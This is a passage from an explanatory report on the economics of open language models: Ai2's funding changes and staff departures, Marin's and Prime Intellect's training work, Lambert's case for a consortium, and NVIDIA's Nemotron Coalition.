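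Such a task has four parts: a situation that software can restore exactly, a goal, tools and a way to grade the result. Suppose a calendar program shows the wrong date after 29 February. The situation is the faulty program and the other software it needs. The goal comes from a user's complaint, and the tools are the ones any programmer would use. The grader is a test that fails until the program shows the right date. The model can attempt the repair a thousand times because the software resets everything after each attempt.

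Programmers routinely save old versions of their code, complaints about it and tests for it. Hall thinks this is why AI agents became useful in software first. A negotiation or a hospital visit leaves no such record, and nobody can restart it from the same point.

Even software records are usually incomplete. SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real programs, started with about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 projects. Only 11,407 of these had been accepted into the program, addressed a reported problem and changed a test. Of those, 2,294 (about 20%) worked as tasks. Others failed because, for instance, nobody could rebuild the old version of the software.

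OpenAI later hired 93 programmers to check 1,699 of the tasks, and they rejected more than two-thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other faults. OpenAI published 500 as a verified set, but a later audit found that about a sixth of those were also broken. Although SWE-bench is used to test models rather than train them, anyone who makes training tasks from software records will lose tasks in the same way. Better filters can improve messy web text, but they cannot add missing tests to software tasks. Hall therefore compares the work to manufacturing.

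In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) also points to this gap, listing open environments for reinforcement learning among badly neglected research questions. He now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for post-training research, so he has an interest in the subject. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), he warns that complete post-training at the highest level is "rapidly becoming less accessible" because it takes so many resources. Open groups may find it easier to share data than the expense of training, since anyone can reuse a published task but each group has to pay for its own training runs.

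Feuer reports that the team behind Snowball built its own system around two open packages, SkyRL and Harbor, because the open tools are immature. The team produced more than 100 post-trained versions of the model. The one it released comes from a family of 14 models, which the team made by fine-tuning, two kinds of training on graded or corrected answers, and merging different versions' weights. Most of these versions got worse on some tests as they improved on others.

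Feuer compares pretraining to a marathon and post-training to a hedge maze. A pretraining team can compare one number with a forecast, but post-training changes many abilities at once. Lambert's list of neglected questions also includes how to predict the results of reinforcement learning from smaller runs. Marin can schedule pretraining much better than post-training. Hall wrote on 3 September that Snowball would be out soon, and it appeared eight weeks later. By Feuer's estimate, it was still nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weights models of its size.

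Snowball did bring in more outside help. Two researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and one from the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany worked on its post-training, including teaching the model to correct its own mistakes. According to Feuer, this was the first time that people outside Stanford and Open Athena had made substantial contributions to Marin. Public discussion had brought the project advice since its early runs, but outside contributors joined the work much later. Post-training may suit outsiders better because they can start from finished weights and run smaller experiments.

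The 535B model now has to go through the same trial and error in post-training. Dial's team kept the design fairly conventional partly so that it could apply what other researchers have learned about reinforcement learning. The team also gained almost four weeks because pretraining ended early. But the 535B model has 23 billion active parameters, compared with about 2 billion for Snowball, so each token takes more than eleven times as much computing and the team has less room for failed attempts. As of early December 2026, Open Athena does not seem to have announced a post-trained version.

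## Money and staff between releases

Marin trained four models of increasing size in eighteen months, which hardly any other group outside the large companies has managed. The table lists language models trained from scratch with at least as many parameters as the same group's previous model. It therefore leaves out smaller research models such as Pythia and Snowball. It also leaves out Apertus 1.5, a new version of Apertus released ten months after the original.

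| Group | Model | Released | Parameters | Months since previous | Size relative to previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | – | – |
| EleutherAI | GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 3 | 2.2× |
| EleutherAI | GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 8 | 3.3× |
| BigScience | BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | – | – |
| Ai2 | Olmo | February 2024 | 7 billion | – | – |
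| Ai2 | Olmo 2 13B | November 2024 | 13 billion | 9 | 1.9× |
| Ai2 | Olmo 2 32B | March 2025 | 32 billion | 4 | 2.5× |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 32 billion | 8 | Same |
| Prime Intellect | INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | – | – |
| Marin | Marin 8B | May 2025 | 8 billion | – | – |
| Marin | Marin 32B | Autumn 2025 | 32 billion | About 5 | 4× |
| Marin | 129B-A16B | May 2026 | 129 billion | About 7 | 4× |
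| Marin | 535B-A23B | November 2026 (end of pretraining) | 535 billion | 6 | 4.1× |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | September 2025 | 70 billion | – | – |

Parameter counts exaggerate Marin's growth, because its last two entries are mixture-of-experts models.

The completed intervals between releases all lasted about nine months or less, so these groups released models fairly quickly until they stopped. By December 2026, EleutherAI had gone 58 months without training a larger model, having turned to research on smaller ones. BigScience had gone 53 months without a second model, and Prime Intellect had gone 24 months. It had been a year since Ai2's Olmo 3.

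### Compute for the work before a run

Chips donated for one training run cover only part of the work of developing a model. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) cites an internal estimate that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If that refers to compute, the final run uses the remaining 18%, and the whole project can need five to six times as much compute as that run.

Trials and tests seem to have taken a smaller share of the computing for BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B, but a group with only enough chips for the final run would still have had to guess many of the run's settings.

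A loan for one run leaves nothing for the next model, which is partly why BigScience never trained a second. The Huang Foundation's gift to Marin covers a year of computing, so the team has some time to prepare a successor, but it will need another donor after that.

More compute can also delay a release. In *Farewell Ai2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert recalls that Ai2 first wanted to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025. The team missed that date but got what he calls a "slim chance" to train a bigger model, and released it in November. He thinks the bigger model was a success, so a regular schedule is not always worth keeping.

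### How Ai2 paid for Olmo

Ai2 had a steadier income than most open groups, so it could pay people between training runs. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014. His company Vulcan funded it first, and then his estate did. By 2026 it had about 200 staff.

The Olmo team also worked on models it had not trained. In autumn 2024 Ai2 released Tülu 3, a post-training project that started from Meta's Llama 3 base model and tried to beat Meta's own post-trained version. Using Llama 3 let Ai2 work on post-training without waiting for a new base model of its own. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the project's paper coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", which means training a model on tasks whose answers software can check.

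Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The family includes base models, "Think" models that write out their reasoning, "Instruct" models for quick answers and tool use, and an "RL Zero" branch for research on reinforcement learning. Ai2 trained the larger Think model on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen 3 32B. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for its 8-billion-parameter version, Ai2 used about 6 trillion. By the compute rule, the run would then have taken roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about as much as Marin 32B.

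Three months before that release, Ai2 won funding for a five-year open-models project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from NVIDIA. Noah Smith of Ai2 and the University of Washington leads it. According to Ai2 (2025), the project also supports researchers at the universities of Washington, Hawai'i at Hilo, New Hampshire and New Mexico. Supermicro supplies computers for it, and the cloud company Cirrascale manages them.

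The award averages about $30 million a year, which must cover work on language, images, video and scientific uses. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* that the cost of training a relevant model is rising from millions of dollars to billions. His estimate is for models close to the best closed ones, and he gives no calculation for it. A billion-dollar model would cost more than six times the whole award. Research models like Olmo can cost much less, but a group with a fixed grant would still fall further behind the frontier each year.

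### Why Ai2 lost its leaders and much of the Olmo team

On 12 March 2026, seven months after the award, Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Board chair Bill Hilf told the technology site GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. The board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht also left, and Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive.

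Hilf said that all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded, but its main backer was changing how it gave money. That backer was by then the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen had left instructions to create. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the foundation was replacing Ai2's general annual funding with grants for specific proposals, and that it was likely to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the foundation said that Ai2's work and mission remained the same and that the foundation's strategy was still developing.

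If the unnamed sources are right, the change from general funding to proposal-based grants matters even if the total stays the same. With general funding, Ai2 could keep the Olmo team employed between models and decide when to train the next one. Under the new arrangement, the foundation could pay for medical or environmental projects but not Olmo. Ai2 would then have the same difficulty as a university group that must apply again for every large run.

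Later in March, Microsoft hired Farhadi, Lebrecht and two senior researchers, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi had helped lead Olmo and the OMAI project. Krishna had led work on Molmo, Ai2's models for images and video. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 employees at Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures". Ten people are about 5% of Ai2's staff, but Olmo lost a much larger share of its team.

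In the same month, Ai2 began using the new OMAI computers near Austin, Texas, which have NVIDIA's B300 chips. Many of its most experienced model builders had left about two months earlier. Hardware grants do not keep people from leaving, and a company can hire a model team much faster than a non-profit can win a grant.

The loss was less damaging because the team had published its data, code and checkpoints, so its successors did not depend on private notes. Ai2 says Google later reproduced the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B on its own chips with different software. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, also returned as its research lead. But published code cannot replace everything experienced people know, and a new team needs time to learn to work together.

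### Careers and credit

Lambert also left Ai2, though not for Microsoft. In Interconnects, he describes researchers who would have liked to become professors but feel they must follow the money into industry. He does not blame them, and admits he nearly did the same. He thinks scientists who want to work for the public good cannot easily get enough support.

Public work also rewards researchers with recognition. Lambert says he was almost unknown when he joined Ai2 in 2023. Many established scientists had moved to companies that published little, which left room for younger people to become known for open research. At Ai2 he could publish nearly everything he did, whereas researchers in closed labs may have nothing to show outsiders after several years.

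The same public record makes these researchers easier to recruit. When Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's Superintelligence team, welcomed the group from Ai2, he praised its release of more than 100 models in a single year and noted how often Hajishirzi is cited. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their posts at the University of Washington, so they could join Microsoft without leaving academia.

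Some of the work of coordinating a project earns little credit. While organising the post-training of Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, Lambert sent 40% more internal messages than anyone else at Ai2, and his colleagues gave him an award as "The Cat Herder". He thinks a big project often needs a year of relationship-building before it succeeds. He writes that after Olmo 3 it was clear that changes were coming, and he never got another large post-training project started. The uncertainty had begun to slow his work before the departures became public.

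Companies face these pressures too. Lambert mentions departures from Alibaba's Qwen team and Meta's move away from its open Llama models. Meta had far more money than Ai2, so a larger budget would not by itself guarantee a steady series of open models, because the people in charge must also keep choosing to fund them.

### Olmo after the departures

In June 2026 there was a dispute over whether Ai2 would stop training Olmo models from scratch. Four months later, Ai2 reported that the next Olmo was in pretraining, so it is training at least one more model this way. Ai2 did not give a release date or model size in the report, so it is too early to tell whether the series will return to its earlier pace.

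The next Olmo will be a mixture-of-experts model with a hybrid design that combines attention with recurrent layers. Attention can look up details anywhere in the earlier text, while recurrent layers keep a compact running summary. Ai2 tested this design in Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model released in March, which reached the same MMLU accuracy as Olmo 3 7B after training on 49% fewer tokens. If each token takes about the same compute to process, that roughly halves the compute needed for this result, although the saving may differ on other tests and at larger sizes.

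Ai2 has kept releasing other work in the meantime. In October it published Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, and AstaBrief, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes scientific reports with citations. On 30 November it released the Olmicro research suite, the first of four releases in a week. The next day it released a 4-billion-parameter research agent, which Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes as trained entirely in simulated search environments.

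Much of Ai2's other recent work is applied, including satellite data, cancer research and simulations for training robots. Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change. Such grants can keep an institute busy and solvent without paying for a new general language model, so the number of Ai2's releases is a poor guide to whether Olmo is secure.

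### The work after a release

A group also has to keep the models it has already released available. In August 2026, Hugging Face roughly tripled Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes and lifted its usual limits on download traffic for Ai2, according to Ai2 (2026). By then, Ai2 had more than 900 models and 1,200 datasets on the site (Ai2, 2026).

Full openness accounts for much of this volume. At 16 bits per weight, one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, so a thousand checkpoints need 64 terabytes. A company that publishes only the finished weights has to store one copy. Hugging Face's help reduces the burden on Ai2 but makes researchers' access to the files depend on another company.

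Users also ask for improvements. Three weeks after releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 published version 3.1, which included a larger Instruct model that users had wanted. For the new Think model, the team continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. That is more than two-fifths of what EleutherAI used for the whole GPT-NeoX-20B project, and on newer chips. The model gained more than 20 points on one instruction-following test and at least four on several others, but the chips and staff were not available for the next base model during that time.

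### Prime Intellect's change of method

Prime Intellect set out to make scattered computers useful for AI research. *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform* (Rowe, 2024) describes a plan to combine the resources of private companies with the public ideals of universities. In July 2024 the company opened an exchange for renting computers and released its own version of DiLoCo. In November it released INTELLECT-1, a model it had trained from scratch over the internet.

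Its next model, INTELLECT-2, appeared in May 2025. It had 32 billion parameters, but Prime Intellect started from an existing Alibaba model and used scattered machines only for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better than pretraining does because much of the computing goes into attempting tasks, which each machine can do without exchanging updates with the others at every step.

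Prime Intellect gave up both training from scratch and training over the internet for INTELLECT-3, released on 26 November 2025. The paper *INTELLECT-3* reports that the team started with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The team then did supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a single cluster of 512 H200 GPUs. The model has 106 billion parameters, ten times as many as INTELLECT-1, but Zhipu had already paid for the pretraining.

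Even so, the work took two months, including trials. If all the chips were in use throughout, it used about 750,000 GPU-hours. BLOOM's final training run took 1.08 million, on much slower chips. Starting from somebody else's weights removes the cost of pretraining, but serious post-training can still cost far more than a volunteer group can afford.

The company's business explains much of the change. SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) notes that developers often adapt an open model instead of training one from scratch, and that Prime Intellect's cloud platform is designed for this. INTELLECT-3 used the same software that the company offers customers, so the model also demonstrated that software. PYMNTS's *Prime Intellect Raises $130 Million to Help Companies Train AI Agents* quotes a blog post in which the company argues that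 pretraining concentrated AI "in a handful of labs" and that reinforcement learning lets other companies train models on their own products.

This argument fits the company's commercial interests and is only partly right. Reinforcement learning lets a business control how its model improves, but the business still needs a base model, which only the few organisations that pretrain good ones can supply.

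Prime Intellect's business has grown quickly. Axios (2026) reported in July that the company had raised $130 million at a valuation of $1 billion, with NVIDIA among the investors. The company said it had more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualised revenue (Silicon Valley Daily, *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect*, 2026). That revenue is more than three times the yearly average of Ai2's OMAI award, though much of it may be spent on the computers that customers rent.

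Prime Intellect has not returned to pretraining in its later releases. Its *INTELLECT-3.1* describes what seems to be the latest model in the series, a version of INTELLECT-3 with more reinforcement learning. In August 2026 the company launched Prime Agent, a program that uses AI models to write software. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 agents rewrote the program in two weeks, using over 200 billion tokens from GLM-5.3, a model made by Zhipu rather than Prime Intellect.

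### Ways to continue with less money

The simplest way to save money is to train smaller models. By the compute rule, Marin's 535B run took as much compute as 29 runs of Olmicro's largest model. A group that trains small models can repeat experiments and publish often, and a model trained for one narrow task can be cheap and useful. Lambert expects many companies to keep releasing such models while fewer give away their strongest ones. But researchers cannot use a small model to study abilities it lacks, and a small model will not replace a strong Chinese model for a business that needs one.

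A group that wants a stronger model can start from another developer's weights, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3 and Prime Intellect for INTELLECT-3. It can then use nearly all its compute for post-training, where open groups are weakest. However, it does not have the original pretraining data to publish, so the model falls short of Ai2's standard of full openness. If the original developer stops releasing models, the group has to find another base or keep improving an old one. Using a base model from China may also rule out some American government customers.

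A wealthy sponsor can also pay for pretraining and salaries, but the group loses some independence. Ai2 had such a sponsor for years, but its prospects changed when the foundation reconsidered what to fund. In his post on consortia, Lambert gives several reasons NVIDIA might withdraw its support for open models. Its own models might compete too successfully with those of its biggest customers, or its chip business might become less profitable. It might also decide to keep its chips and best models for itself. None of this has happened, but a group with a single sponsor has little protection if it does.

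Selling products gives a group an income that doesn't depend on a donor's approval. It also brings contact with users, which the Apertus team waited a year for. But Prime Intellect's customers can already download good base models for free. As long as they can, training another one like INTELLECT-1 would cost the company a lot and earn it little more than it could by helping people adapt models from Zhipu or NVIDIA.

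## Companies sharing the cost: the Nemotron Coalition and the case for a consortium

Prime Intellect's customers can start from free base models only while someone else pays for pretraining. In April 2026, after a conversation with Marin's Percy Liang, Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that companies will eventually have to pay for such models together. The closest existing example is the Nemotron Coalition, which NVIDIA founded in March 2026. Its members pool data and expertise, but NVIDIA supplies the compute, so it has not yet tested whether companies will share the cost.

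### Lambert's argument

Lambert reasons from three premises to a conclusion:

1. Training a model close to the best closed ones is starting to cost billions of dollars instead of millions.
2. Selling access to such a model is also becoming more profitable, so fewer companies will give their best one away.
3. Meanwhile, more businesses are coming to rely on open-weights models and want to be sure of getting the next version.
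4. Few of these businesses could pay for a model alone, but many would pay a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost. They will therefore fund a shared set of open models.

He calls this outcome inevitable but gives no date. He has also campaigned since 2025 for more American investment in open models, so he has reason to hope he is right.

The most disputable premise is that companies will stop giving away their best models. Lambert expects three Chinese startups, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, to show signs of financial trouble in the coming years if they keep giving theirs away. A reader of Interconnects replied that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek have much more money and are under less pressure. This is a serious exception because American businesses already depend on Alibaba's Qwen models, among others.

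More companies also release open models now than when Lambert wrote. In *Latest open artifacts (#22)*, published in June, Brand and Lambert (2026) described a shift from a handful of mostly Chinese developers to a wide range of companies around the world. After Amazon released Ergo in December, Brand said on his podcast with Lambert that "everyone in the US seems to be releasing their own models". This growth does not refute Lambert's prediction, which concerns companies' strongest models. But Ergo's revenue terms suggest a way to pay for open models without a consortium.

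The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption. Businesses will pay for a shared model only if they cannot get a good enough one for less, and they can currently download models from China or NVIDIA for free. A consortium would probably form only after several of these suppliers had stopped or raised their prices. Lambert mentions another possible trigger, which is that companies might withhold their best closed models from the public entirely, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos Preview. More institutions would then want to make sure that good open models existed.

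### Why a company might refuse to pay

Suppose 50 companies want an open model and the training run costs $2 billion. If they split the cost equally, each pays $40 million. (With ten members, each would pay $200 million.) Suppose also that the model is worth $100 million to each company over the year before a better one replaces it. Each of the 50 is then $60 million better off, and together they get $5 billion of value for $2 billion.

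If one company refuses to join, the other 49 can still go ahead with $1.96 billion. Their model would be trained with 2% less compute and would be almost indistinguishable from the one originally planned. The company that refused can download the weights like everybody else, so it gains nearly $100 million, while those that paid gain about $60 million. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Every member can make the same calculation, and if enough of them refuse to pay, nobody gets a model.

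The organisers could promise to start only if all 50 companies sign. A company that refused would then get no model, so it would do better to pay. But the companies would have to believe that the organisers would turn down $1.96 billion because one company had not signed. The promise also has no effect on a fifty-first company, which can wait for the release.

Membership therefore has to buy something that outsiders cannot download. Lambert suggests a say in development, for instance over model sizes, or early access that lets members prepare their own software. If the model's value is spread evenly over its year of use, the example gives a rough idea of how much early access would have to offer:

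| What the company does | Value of the model | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | $100 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| Stays out; everyone gets the weights at once | About $100 million | None | About $100 million |
| Stays out; outsiders wait three months | About $75 million | None | About $75 million |
| Stays out; outsiders wait five months | About $58 million | None | About $58 million |

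Early access alone makes joining worthwhile only if outsiders have to wait almost five months. For the public, that delay would more than double the gap between open and closed models, which Mozilla estimated at four months. CoreWeave got a one-week head start with GPT-NeoX-20B. A shorter delay could work if members also valued their influence over development, but influence is harder to share than early access. A single training run cannot give a bank the small model it wants for its own servers and also give a software company the most capable model possible.

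The price may also be too low. According to Turing Post, Bryan Catanzaro, an NVIDIA vice-president who helps lead its work on Nemotron models, estimates that building the model itself usually takes less than a third of the compute, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic training text and other preparations. His estimate is a little less extreme than Ai2's 82%. If costs are proportional to compute, a project with a $2 billion final run would cost more than $6 billion, or over $120 million for each of the 50 members. That is more than the model is worth to them in this example, so the consortium would need more members, a cheaper model or a more valuable one.

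### One team and many members

Lambert's essay is subtitled "And yes, I hate consortia too." His instinct is that a consortium will fail, because the people who train a model must make all its parts fit together and focus on their own needs rather than try to serve every possible user. He still expects the economic pressure to bring a consortium about eventually, but does not explain how it would overcome this difficulty.

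NVIDIA had trouble coordinating model development even among its own groups. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview recorded in January 2026, Catanzaro recalled that separate groups used to build overlapping models and datasets and publish papers that hardly acknowledged one another. Each group also needed its own chips. He considered banning AI papers by anyone outside the Nemotron project, but decided this would only cause resentment.

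NVIDIA divided the project into about twenty areas and gave each a "pilot in command", who collects ideas, has people test them and then has to decide. Catanzaro stresses that this is "not a committee structure". Researchers also test a hundred ideas together to see whether the combination beats the previous model, since changes that help separately may not help together.

A consortium could copy this arrangement by having its members agree on the aims, such as the languages and the range of model sizes, and leaving the technical decisions to a single team. BigScience relied mostly on consensus, but none of its participants had $40 million at stake.

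### What Linux had that a model lacks

Companies already share the cost of some of the world's most important software. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit, collects yearly dues from its member companies and hosts shared projects, including the Linux operating system. Members also pay their own engineers to work on the code. Thousands of companies contribute to Linux, even though anyone can use it without contributing. One reason is that when a company fixes a fault for its own purposes, getting the fix into the shared version saves it from having to add the fix again to every new release.

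Engineers can build an operating system through small changes, each useful as soon as it is added. Members of a consortium have to pay for most of a pretraining run before it produces anything they can use. Code written ten years ago can also still work, whereas a model needs replacing within a year or so, and the members have to pay for most of the next one from scratch.

Lambert compares open models to Linux in Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*. Once Linux was big enough, its success became self-sustaining because it was the best tool for many jobs. He thinks open models have only a narrow path to the same position. He also considers a model with public data, code and training recipe a closer equivalent to Linux than one with only public weights.

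Another difference, pointed out by a reader of Interconnects, is that Linux companies compete on the products they build around the shared core, while an AI lab's model *is* its product. A lab would therefore want the shared model to stay a little worse than its own, and would keep its best training methods to itself. The reader thought that adding Google or Meta as an equal partner would create this problem from the first day.

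This is a good objection to a consortium of AI labs, but it is weaker against the one Lambert describes, whose members would mainly be users. DoorDash, for example, sells deliveries, so it may lose very little if a rival runs the same language model, just as it loses little if a rival runs Linux.

### The Nemotron Coalition

NVIDIA's coalition consists mostly of AI companies. Nemotron is NVIDIA's name for its family of language models and the data and software behind them. On 16 March 2026 NVIDIA announced eight founding members and what it expected from each:

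| Member | Known for | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Language models | Building the first base model with NVIDIA |
| Black Forest Labs | Image and video models | Skills in handling images and other media |
| Cursor | A programming tool | Test data and requirements from real use |
| LangChain | Software for building AI agents | Tool use and long tasks |
| Perplexity | AI search | Experience in developing models for a large public |
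| Reflection AI | Open-weights models | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | Models for Indian languages | Languages, local culture and voice |
| Thinking Machines Lab | A platform for adapting models | Collaboration on data |

Members "may contribute" data, tests, research and experts, wording that leaves them a lot of freedom. The announcement mentions no membership fee. Turing Post concluded that NVIDIA and Mistral would do the central work at first, while Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab mainly lent the project their reputations.

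By June the members also included the South Korean company Naver, the French startup H Company, and Nous Research, which had organised Consilience. Prime Intellect (2026) joined on 4 June. It brought more than 2,500 reinforcement learning environments, built with over 400 contributors, and the software to run them. David Hall of Marin thinks open groups most lack practice tasks of this kind. Prime Intellect promised to publish all its contributions under open licences at the same time as the Nemotron models.

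Prime Intellect benefits in return because it sells a service that adapts Nemotron models to a customer's own data, which it advertised for Nemotron 3 from the day of release. Members like this gain technical help, publicity and probably early access, which outsiders don't get by downloading the models. They contribute work that suits their own business, so joining is an easier decision than handing over $40 million.

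Two groups that previously tried to train models over the internet are now helping to improve one that a chip maker trains in its own cloud. Both can continue their own projects, but the coalition fits Prime Intellect's earlier move away from pretraining.

### Nemotron 4 so far

The base model by NVIDIA and Mistral is meant to be the foundation of Nemotron 4. (NVIDIA also used the name "Nemotron-4" for two unrelated releases in 2024.) Employees on the project told The Information that they expected the largest version to have at least a trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (August 2026). Final training was not complete, but they thought the model might be ready as early as late autumn. NVIDIA did not confirm the details.

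On 1 December NVIDIA gave a later date, early 2027, for the first model, Nemotron 4 Super. Two others will follow, Ultra for harder tasks and Lightning for cheap, routine ones, according to IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026). The partners named for the series include Mistral, Perplexity, the data company Databricks and three security companies, CrowdStrike and the newcomers ReversingLabs and Veracode.

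If NVIDIA keeps to this date, the coalition will have produced its first Nemotron 4 model in ten months to a year, faster than the public consortia produced their first models. But NVIDIA began with its own chips, an earlier generation of models and about 500 people working almost full-time on Nemotron, so a fairer comparison is Apertus 1.5, which took ten months. NVIDIA has kept releasing smaller models in the meantime, including Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August.

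### What the members decide

Turing Post reports that Catanzaro describes the coalition as a series of separate projects, each with its own partners, goals, licence and agreed contributions. A member can therefore choose which projects to join and what to contribute, and it keeps control of its own models. NVIDIA and Mistral pretrain the first base model. More partners join in post-training, where each can push the model towards the uses it cares about.

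NVIDIA keeps the decisions that matter most for a steady supply of models. The legal notice under the coalition's founding announcement leaves the development, release and timing of features to NVIDIA's "sole discretion". Companies often include such notices to protect themselves, but this one means that members cannot hold NVIDIA to a date. NVIDIA also controls the compute, so members would need another supplier to finish a model without NVIDIA.

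Catanzaro told Lambert that organisations that work with NVIDIA will "have a say in how Nemotron evolves". ByteByteGo, which also interviewed him, reports that the coalition is supposed to let partners shape models while NVIDIA is still building them. This could give partners influence over details such as test data and tool use, but NVIDIA can still reject their advice. Turing Post called the coalition "open in output and centralized in coordination" and found no sign of democratic governance.

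Having one company direct the work avoids the problem that worries Lambert. But it gives a business that depends on Nemotron less security than it would have in a consortium where it had a vote and a share of the chips.

### Why a chip maker pays

The coalition avoids the free-rider problem because NVIDIA expects to gain enough from open models to pay for the compute itself. Catanzaro told Interconnects that this was "actually a business decision" and not charity.

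His main reason is chip design. NVIDIA has to decide years ahead which calculations its chips should do fastest, and that depends on how people will train and run models. Customers such as Meta have spent heavily to learn this and will not share all of it, but NVIDIA can find out by training its own models. For example, it pretrained its larger Nemotron models with numbers of about four bits, a format it was building its Blackwell chips to handle quickly. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that the training runs also test the storage and networks in NVIDIA's data centres.

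NVIDIA also expects open models to bring in more chip customers. In its annual report, NVIDIA told investors that it had sped up its open releases "in support of market development".

In November, Lambert added a defensive motive in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026). If a few customers come to dominate AI, they can develop their own chips and cut into NVIDIA's profits. NVIDIA is exposed to this risk because the largest cloud and consumer internet companies accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to April 2026. In its report for that quarter, NVIDIA also warns that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if people run it on competitors' platforms. NVIDIA therefore has a reason to make its own open models as well as support others, since it can design its own to run best on its chips.

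The $2 billion run is a small cost for NVIDIA, equal to about two days' revenue. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July. The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia* (2026) suggests that NVIDIA may be the only company that can afford to give its models away, because it earns the money back on hardware.

NVIDIA's spending on open models is less clear. The Decoder reports that the company plans to invest $26 billion in them over five years, and that executives confirmed this to WIRED. But AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* describes the figure in NVIDIA's filings as the total of its agreements to rent cloud computing. Those agreements cover research and development in general as well as DGX Cloud, NVIDIA's service for customers, so the share for open models may be much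 smaller.

### What could make NVIDIA stop

Competition with customers seems the most pressing of Lambert's reasons why NVIDIA might withdraw. Companies that buy billions of dollars' worth of chips may object if NVIDIA uses the profits to give away models that compete with theirs. But NVIDIA also wants to limit these customers' power, so success with Nemotron would give it reasons both to stop and to continue.

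A fall in chip profits looks further off. Lambert gives the example of 2031, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might be rich enough to make their own chips, leaving NVIDIA without spare cash for open models. In the summer of 2026, NVIDIA's revenue was still twice that of a year before. The remaining possibility is that NVIDIA's models become so good that it keeps them, and its chips, to build superintelligence for itself. Catanzaro says NVIDIA is not trying to build a service like ChatGPT, but it could change its plans if the reward were large enough.

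In his April essay, Lambert did not consider a change of leadership, although he mentioned Meta's retreat from open models and had just seen the departures at Ai2. When Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive in November, Lambert called it a major setback for open models in the United States. He wrote that the financial motives remain, but that supporting an open ecosystem is more of a puzzle than an engineering problem, and that NVIDIA had relied heavily on Huang to run the business.

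The announcement of 1 December came less than three weeks later and confirmed that Nemotron 4 was going ahead. NVIDIA had probably paid for much of that work by then, so the new leaders had little to gain by cancelling it. More money will be at stake when they decide whether to fund the next generation.

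## How the results compare with corporate open releases

Users can compare the consortia's models with the many open-weights families that companies give away, such as Nemotron. The largest consortium training runs now use about as much compute as those behind some well-known company models. The resulting models perform worse than that compute would suggest, but they come with far more of the training record and usually a simpler licence.

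### Compute

The compute rule puts all the pretraining runs on one scale. The table's parameter and token counts for the newer Chinese models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K2* (2025).

| Model | Trained by | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Share of Marin 535B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis and outside contributors | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 1% |
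| Snowball | Marin | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI and outside contributors | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 70% |
| Marin 535B-A23B | Marin | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
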